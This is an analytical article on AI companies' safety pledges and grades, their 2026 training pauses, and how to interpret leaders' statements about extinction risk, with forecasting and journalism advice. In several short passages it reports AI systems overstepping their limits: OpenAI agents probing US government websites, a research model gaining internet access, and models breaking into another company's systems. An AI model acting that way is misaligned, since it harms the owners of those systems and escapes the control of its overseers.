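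The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average for that was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

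A company can score zero in this study without having broken a promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company with excellent defences may keep them secret to avoid helping attackers, and some of the 16 companies barely develop their own models. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company can score well by continuing what it was already doing.

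The same problem affects the promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In its progress report, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Anthropic had published its policy even earlier, so both companies had already done what they promised to do about publishing a framework.

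The promise may have changed what other companies did. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had published none before Seoul. Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models. It said a final version would follow within three months, but it took six. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, but neither had published a full framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

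OpenAI made its best-known promise about safety research in July 2023, when it announced a new team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

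The sentence gave a number and a time span but was still vague. According to *Fortune*'s sources, nobody had settled whether OpenAI owed the team a fifth of the computing power every year, a twentieth every year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The four years also run until July 2027. OpenAI has far more computing power now than in 2023, so a fifth of what it had then would be a small share of today's supply. The company may since have used that much on alignment, but it has published no figures that would show whether it has. Still, as a forecast of what the new team would receive, the announcement proved badly wrong within a year.

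In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind those the policy required. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so before releasing the model it applied the stricter safeguards the policy called for. Anthropic kept its promise, but about a week earlier it had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

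In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that politicians had turned against regulation and that one company could hardly meet the policy's highest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. *TIME* reported that the new version still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

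The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. The company kept its promise when that required adding safeguards to a product, but revised it when keeping it might have required stopping. The 2023 policy was therefore a good guide to what Anthropic would do with its next model, but a weaker one for models several years away. Anthropic had been open about this possibility, since the original policy let its board approve changes.

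The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI paused that August after concluding that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the evidence on Astra as preliminary, so the company seems to have acted before it was sure.

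The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Astra was publicly available by mid-September. The framework had promised time for more safeguards and had not ruled out an eventual release, so OpenAI kept its word, but the extra time amounted to only about two weeks.

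Critics of AI companies often compile lists of broken promises. Most include OpenAI's 20% promise and Anthropic's promise to pause, but they usually omit the August pause and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The lists also don't give the total number of promises, and breaking ten out of twelve would be much worse than breaking ten out of two hundred. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their 30 indicators before looking for evidence, which is the main reason to prefer their study to a list. However, the study counts every indicator equally, even though halting a dangerous model is more important than running a prize for finding software bugs.

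### Do worried leaders run more careful companies?

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most detailed comparison of companies. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The table covers the seven developers whose leaders' views on catastrophe, or silence about it, are on record, and leaves out Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both received a D−. The grades for risk assessment cover the testing that companies carried out rather than what they had promised.

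| Company | What its leaders have said | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement; 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Altman signed; odds of extinction "very low" in July 2026 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed; risk "definitely non-zero" | C | C+ |
| Meta | Zuckerberg did not sign; called takeover fears "hysterical" in 2016 | D+ | D+ |
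| xAI | Musk did not sign; 10 to 20% chance of AI going "bad" | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | Almost nothing | F | F |
| Mistral | Plays the risk down, according to the institute | F | F |

The three leaders who signed the extinction statement run the three companies with the best grades. If signing were unrelated to safety practices, the chance of the three signatories taking the top three places out of seven would be 1 in 35. That looks like good evidence that stated worry goes with more careful conduct.

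This result depends heavily on how one measures worry, however. Someone going by recent statements might count Amodei, Hassabis and Musk as worried and leave out Altman because of his "very low" remark. Those three executives' companies rank first, third and fifth of the seven, which adds up to 9. Three companies chosen at random would have a total that low or lower 20% of the time, so the ranking could easily be luck. Changing two labels removes most of the evidence, and statistical methods can't fix that with only seven companies.

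The index also partly measures what companies say. One indicator is a company's openness about extreme risks, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so leaders can raise their company's grade by voicing concern. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places overall. But the same three companies also lead on risk assessment, so what they say can't fully explain their grades.

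Those companies have other things in common. They build some of the most capable models, so they have the most dangers to test for, and governments and journalists watch them closely. Their founders also came from the same small research community, where worrying about AI was normal. Wealth explains less, since Meta has more money than OpenAI or Anthropic but scored a full grade lower than either on risk assessment. Even Anthropic and OpenAI got no higher than a D+ for existential safety, the category that matters most for extinction, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI.

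Musk's record shows how hard it is to predict conduct from stated belief. He has warned about AI for longer than any other leader in the table, and his estimate is close to Amodei's. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. The institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and found nothing in the company's framework that links a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking in half a year. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so any favouritism would have raised xAI's grade and can't explain why it is low.

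Musk's warnings may have been insincere. But he started xAI years behind its rivals, and he may sincerely believe that he has to catch up before he can be careful, or that AI will be safer in his hands than in Altman's. He also runs several other companies and may not have paid much attention to how xAI tests its models. Amodei and Musk are the only leaders in the table who have given a number, and their numbers are similar even though their companies are at nearly opposite ends of the ranking.

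### When leaders became more alarmed

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its size, founders and legal position change slowly. OpenAI is a natural company to compare this way. In the interview published on 12 September 2026, Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Three days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he thought OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it.

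OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the halt on about 25 September, just after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the decision as coming hours after that disclosure. If the dates OpenAI later gave are right, the halt began several days before the public knew of it, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

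The halt is consistent with what Altman had said, but it hardly tested whether he would act on it at the company's expense. It lasted only eleven days, and investors may well have wanted the company to find out why its models were getting onto the internet. A pause of several months during which a rival took OpenAI's customers would be a better test. Altman's decision to postpone the share sale until 2027 probably disappointed investors more than the halt did, though companies also postpone sales for ordinary financial reasons.

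On 30 July Altman called the odds of extinction "very low", and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anyone who took "very low" to mean that the company saw no reason to slow down would have been wrong. The statement and the pause are consistent, because OpenAI paused over cyberattacks, which can do enormous damage without killing everyone. The written threshold in OpenAI's framework predicted the pause far better than anything Altman had said about extinction.

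When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. But less than a month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said that two concerns had persuaded him over the preceding months. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer.

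On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had decided the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. The 2023 policy would have required a pause in a similar situation. Anthropic had dropped that promise nine months earlier but carried out a small version of it anyway.

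Amodei's stated p(doom) alone gave no reason to expect a delay in November 2026 rather than in any earlier month. It barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic trained one model after another. His view of how quickly AI was improving did change in 2026.

### How much did the delay cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

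A six-week delay can shrink to three days because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend December finding better methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the original run would have. Amodei was also describing how far Anthropic might fall behind its competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world gained. A delay can be a real sacrifice for a company even if it does very little for anyone else. Amodei's figure is therefore more useful for judging whether he meant his warnings, because it measures what Anthropic gave up.

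Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The less publicised measure could therefore slow AI progress much more than the six-week delay, provided Anthropic keeps it up for years, but so far the company has called the rule an experiment.

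Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about AI, harshly criticized the measures as far too weak for a danger of this size. After Amodei's September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. Someone who believed in a 25% chance of disaster might be expected to do more, but the measures would be even more surprising from someone who thought the danger was negligible.

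Outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case it would have given up little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff also moved from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment. It is hard to see why a company would move staff for show when it could have announced the delay without moving them.

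Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which were publicly traded by then, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's price is weak evidence, since the shares had been falling the week before and other news may have moved them. But a costly signal has to cost the company something on balance, and shareholders who expected the delay to hurt the business should have sold. At the same time, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That decision may be better evidence, because a model that few customers can use earns less money.

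### What the companies asked governments for

Leaders who think AI might kill everyone should want governments to restrain it, so their companies' public positions on regulation are one test of whether they act on that belief. In 2024, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before. Meta also opposed the bill, but Zuckerberg had not signed the statement. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, which was consistent with his warnings about AI.

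The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic widened in the following year. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian successor that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Political donations showed the same split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state rules. He gave as an individual, and OpenAI did not contribute. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

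The Future of Life Institute concluded that the public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies did, partly because of their stance on legislation. The institute campaigns for strict laws, so it may be quick to see opposition to a bill as hypocrisy. A company can sincerely fear AI and still think that a bill is badly drafted, or that one federal law would work better than fifty state laws, so opposition to a single bill is weak evidence of insincerity. It is harder to excuse a company that opposes every binding rule for several years and proposes no alternative that would constrain it.

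In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government measures to help AI companies slow down together. It made detailed proposals on defence against cyberattacks, but on slowing down it said only that concrete proposals would follow "soon". On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They were now defending a limit on the product that OpenAI was founded to build, but they didn't name the limit, so the statement commits the company to much less than a specific limit would.

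Amodei's proposals of the same day were more specific. He asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous models and would bar companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. He wants strict rules only when they bind his competitors too. This can be read cynically, but a sincerely worried leader would want the same thing, because a rule that binds everyone doesn't make Anthropic fall behind.

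Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A general slowdown can suit the leader, because it gives competitors less chance to overtake. This weakens the September essay as evidence of fear. The objection applies less to the November delay, which gave competitors six weeks to catch up.

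### Why a worried leader might carry on

The most common objection to AI leaders' warnings is that nobody who believed them would keep building. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the post about Anthropic's delay, gives the usual reply, which is that stopping alone could make a bad outcome more likely. Amodei might think, for example, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does.

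Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if Anthropic wins the race and 40% if another company does, and that Anthropic has an even chance of winning. The overall risk is then 30% if Anthropic stays in the race and 40% if it leaves. Staying makes sense unless Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to add more than ten percentage points of risk. A leader who thinks the danger is twenty times smaller, 1% if their own company wins and 2% if another does, faces a risk of 1.5% by staying and 2% by leaving, and by the same reasoning will also stay. So we can't tell from a leader's decision to race whether they think the risk is high or low.

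The two leaders should differ in how much they will spend on safety. If a safeguard cut the risk from their own company by a tenth without slowing the company down, it would remove one percentage point of overall risk by the worried leader's estimate and a twentieth of a point by the other's. So the worried leader should be willing to spend about twenty times as much on it. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company says it won't pass this on to customers. Spending like this suggests concern more strongly than staying in the race suggests a lack of it.

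Amodei doesn't quite accept Dearnaley's account of his motives. In his November essay, he denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and writes that Anthropic means to set an example that competitors will feel pressure to follow. But he writes in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders couldn't tell when that condition had been met, so the promise resembles the vague statements in his interviews more than the written threshold that made OpenAI pause in August.

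Another weakness of the argument from competition is that it can excuse almost anything, because every company can say that the others are worse. People inside the companies do take the pressure seriously. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Within five months, OpenAI had paused twice and Anthropic had delayed a training run without an agreement, so the pressure evidently allows pauses of a few weeks, though it may not allow a pause of a year.

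Regulation explains some of the precautions better than belief does. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and European law imposes similar duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists largely to meet such requirements, and the company says its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further. A framework published in 2023, before these laws applied, is better evidence of a company's intentions than one published in 2026. The law explains the pauses less well. In September, the week OpenAI's second pause became public, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

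After leaders' beliefs, new evidence is the strongest explanation for what the companies did in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, and by the autumn Anthropic could see its own research speeding up. Leaders might have slowed down after that whether they had always been worried or had not been worried at all. Altman and Amodei had described the danger very differently, yet they took rather similar steps within three months of each other.

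## How far should a forecaster move on such a statement?

A company's actions are usually better evidence than its leader's statements, but a forecaster often has only a statement. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to decide how much the statement should count.

The forecaster starts by choosing an event and a date. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave similar advice to climate scientists in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They pointed out that readers told that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents is very unlikely may disagree about what counts as large, as well as what "very unlikely" means. Amodei's "really, really badly" has the same problem, so the forecaster could use a much clearer event, such as "AI causes human extinction by the end of 2040".

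Next, the forecaster writes down a prior, their probability for the hypothesis before they take the statement into account. They then estimate how probable the statement would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds, which the forecaster records with the date so they can check them later.

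### A refusal, worked through

Suppose a chief executive declines to say how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2040. A forecaster wants to know whether the executive is worried, meaning that the executive privately puts the odds above 5%. In this invented example, the forecaster's prior that the executive is worried is 30%, and the forecaster thinks that 80% of worried executives and 60% of unworried ones would decline to answer.

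Out of 100 such executives, 30 would be worried, and 24 of those (80%) would refuse, as would 42 of the 70 unworried ones (60%). Worried executives would therefore account for 24 of the 66 refusals, or 36%. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, which turns odds of 30 to 70 into odds of 40 to 70. If only 20% of unworried executives would refuse, the ratio is 4 and the probability that an executive who refuses is worried rises to 63%.

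| Worried executives who would refuse | Unworried executives who would refuse | Likelihood ratio | Chance of worry after a refusal | Chance of worry after any answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |

When almost everyone would refuse to answer, as in the top row, a refusal provides almost no evidence. The fact that an executive answered provides more, even before the forecaster considers what the answer was.

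The result depends heavily on how many unworried executives would refuse, which nobody has measured. The research on earnings calls suggests that many would, and Altman and Hassabis gave reasons for refusing that would suit an unworried executive as well as a worried one. The top two rows are therefore more realistic than the bottom one. The bottom row is a better fit for a withheld test result, because a company with a good result would usually want to publish it.

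A forecaster should not apply the same likelihood ratio each time the same executive refuses. Three refusals with a ratio of 1.33 each would raise the probability from 30% to 50% if they were independent. But an executive who refuses on principle, or on a lawyer's advice, will refuse every time, so the second and third refusals add very little evidence.

### What the speaker believes and what is true

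A forecaster may care more about whether AI will cause extinction than about what the executive believes. The refusal is much weaker evidence about extinction than about those beliefs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster's estimate of extinction by 2040 is 10%. They think there is a 48% chance that the executive is worried if extinction is coming and a 28% chance if it isn't, because insiders would probably notice some signs of a real danger. These figures give the 30% prior used above for the executive being worried. If the forecaster learned for certain that the executive was worried, their estimate of extinction would rise from 10% to 16%.

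A refusal leaves the forecaster unsure whether the executive is worried, so it has a smaller effect. If 60% of unworried executives would refuse, the estimate of extinction risk rises from 10% to 10.5%. If only 20% would, it rises to 12.8%. If the refusal is evidence about extinction only because it suggests worry, it can't raise the estimate above 16%.

The limit of 16% depends on how much the executive knows about the danger. If executives' fears have nothing to do with the real danger, the 48% and 28% should be equal, and the forecaster should stay at 10% even if an executive admits to being terrified. When the company has measured something, such as the number of security incidents last quarter, the executive's belief is nearly the same as the truth, so the forecaster should update about as much on what is true as on what the executive believes.

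### How low is "very low"?

Altman refused to give a number but called the odds of extinction "very low". To use that phrase as evidence, a forecaster has to judge how likely people with different private estimates would be to choose it.

In March 1951, an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed considerably lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

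Intelligence analysts and policy officials agreed more closely about "unlikely" than about "serious possibility" when Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 officials for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. About 80% of each group put "unlikely" between 10% and 30%, but only about half of each came within ten points of the most common answer for "serious possibility".

Ordinary readers vary more in how they interpret such phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people what probability the phrase was meant to convey in the IPCC's 2007 report. The median answer was 33% among people who saw only the words, and 17% among those who also saw a numerical range. A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities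 closer to 50% than the scientists intended, as Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*.

Even official definitions conflict. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5 to 20%, so they would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but the IPCC would not. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people what range they thought each phrase in the American definitions covered. Participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets.

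None of these studies tested Altman's exact words, but *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined results from earlier research on 115 expressions. On average, people took "very unlikely" to mean a chance of about 12% and "very low chance" to mean 14%, although the second figure comes from only 27 ratings. Paraphrase can raise the implied odds further. TMZ summarised Altman's answer as AI "probably won't kill us all", and on Kent's proposed scale for intelligence reports, "probably not" means a chance of about 30%.

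The table isn't enough to conclude that Altman's estimate is 14%. It also puts "non-negligible chance" at 60%, again from 27 ratings, and Hassabis is unlikely to have meant anything so high when he called the risk "probably non-negligible". People also use such words differently depending on the stakes. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche, possibly because some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. An executive who thinks about extinction in the same way would call a 1% chance alarming, while another might call 4% "very low" because survival is still much more likely.

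A forecaster can allow for this by considering several estimates the executive might privately hold. The table gives invented probabilities for an executive in Altman's position.

| Private estimate of extinction | Probability before the statement | Chance of saying "very low" | Probability after the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 25% | 60% | 34% |
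| 1 to 5% | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| 5 to 20% | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Above 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

The chance that the executive's estimate is above 5% falls from 30% to about 10%. The phrase is much weaker evidence about which lower estimate the executive holds, so the forecaster still can't tell whether it is one in 2,000 or one in 30.

Even the fall to 10% depends on the executive being fairly honest. Suppose executives with high estimates often say "very low" to reassure people, so that 50% of those in the 5 to 20% group and 30% of those above 20% would use the phrase. The chance that this executive's estimate is above 5% then falls only to 25%.

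Looking at how the same person uses the phrase elsewhere may help. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that people differ from one another in how they use such words but are each fairly consistent, though other studies dispute this. If Altman had called some other risk "very low" and also put a number on it, that number would be a better guide to his meaning than the average of what other people mean by the phrase.

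### When several leaders say the same thing

Five leaders who call the risk serious are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they reached that view independently. Suppose each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of extinction. If the five were independent, their combined ratio would be 2^5, or 32, which would raise a 10% estimate to 78%. If all five leaders had simply accepted the same argument, the four later statements would add nothing, and the estimate would rise only to 18%.

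AI leaders are much closer to the second case. Several come from the same small research community, and they read the same papers and one another's interviews. Amodei, Musk and Hinton have given similar estimates, perhaps partly because they had heard each other's.

AI executives also share incentives. Axios notes that leading AI companies are under pressure from shareholders and investors to build quickly, and that the companies' share sales could add to that pressure. If it would lead any chief executive to sound reassuring, five reassuring statements are hardly better evidence than one. The forecaster should ask how surprising each new statement would be to someone who had already heard the others. A warning from an academic with different evidence and no shares in these companies would usually add more than a warning from a fifth executive.

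Pooling opinions works well when people make different mistakes. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But pooling can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

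### Have leaders' forecasts come true?

AI leaders have predicted the speed of AI progress better than most people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

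Some of the other groups' errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

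However, forecasters outside the companies have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in its survey was 40% for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

Leaders' forecasts look worse when graded strictly. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its list is not a fair sample. It also holds forecasts to their deadlines, whereas Todd gives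 leaders credit for events that happen somewhat late.

Leaders of AI companies have advantages in predicting capabilities that they lack in predicting catastrophe. They see unreleased models and help decide what their companies build next. Their successful predictions may also have been partly luck, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found AI companies, and when progress is rapid they look like good forecasters even if they have no special skill. Whether people can keep control of very capable AI is a separate question, and leaders have no past extinctions to learn from.

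By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so a forecaster can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose view of extinction to trust. The participants were not AI executives, though, and many of the questions concerned climate technology or weapons, so the result may not apply to people who are good at predicting AI in particular.

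AI leaders' record of predicting capabilities can indirectly affect a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AI far more capable than people by 2040, and a 10% chance that such AI would then cause extinction, for an overall risk of 5%. If the forecaster raises the first figure to 70% because of the leaders' record, the overall risk becomes 7%, even though the record gives no reason to change the 10%.

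Forecasters can't learn from their mistakes about extinction as they can from mistakes about benchmarks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies", meaning that it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant one. A forecaster can still practise on questions about the leaders themselves, such as whether an executive who has just refused to give a figure for the risk will publicly give one above 5% by the end of 2027. That is less likely than the executive privately holding such a figure, because many people never reveal theirs.

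Forecasters usually score such a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast that the executive will give a high figure scores 0.64 if they do and 0.04 if they don't. After a few dozen statements, the forecaster can compare their average score with the average they would have got by keeping every prior unchanged. If the unchanged priors did better, the forecaster has probably been reading too much into what executives say.

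## How should journalists ask about risk and report the answers?

Forecasters mostly learn what AI leaders have said from news reports, and reporters sometimes change an estimate when they repeat it. In October 2026, Nolan reported in *Fortune* that Amodei had put his p(doom), "the probability that AI destroys humanity", at between 10% and 25%. Nolan did not mention when or where Amodei had given that range. It probably came from a podcast three years earlier, in which Amodei was talking about a different outcome.

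### How Amodei's estimate became an extinction forecast

Amodei has given at least three public estimates. In July 2023 he told a *Fortune* conference that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). That October, on Logan Bartlett's podcast, he put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

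None of these phrases has to mean extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a civilization-scale catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive it. As a made-up example, if only a fifth of the risk Amodei described in October 2023 was a risk of extinction, his range for extinction would be 2 to 5%. The episode page for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) lists "Will AI destroy humanity?" and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" as separate chapters almost 40 minutes apart.

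Some outlets repeated the October estimate accurately, including Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), but others changed it. Within three weeks, NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) quoted the full range but put "one-in-four" in the headline. After the 2025 interview, Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the new figure to two very different outcomes.

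| Report | What Amodei had said | New wording | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsBusters | 10 to 25%, "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | One-in-four chance of destroying humans | Lost the lower figure, added extinction |
| Axios, 2025 | 25%, "really, really badly" | Exact quote, next to a definition of p(doom) as AI destroying humanity | Implied extinction |
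| Windows Central | 25%, "really, really badly" | 25% for job losses and security risks, then for "AI dooming us all" | Added two outcomes |
| Nolan | Probably the October 2023 range | 10 to 25% that AI destroys humanity | Lost the date, added extinction |

Axios had some excuse, since Amodei was answering a question about his p(doom). The job losses in Windows Central's headline probably came from the same interview, where he also discussed white-collar unemployment. He hedged his unemployment forecast too, saying "you can't be sure", according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025).

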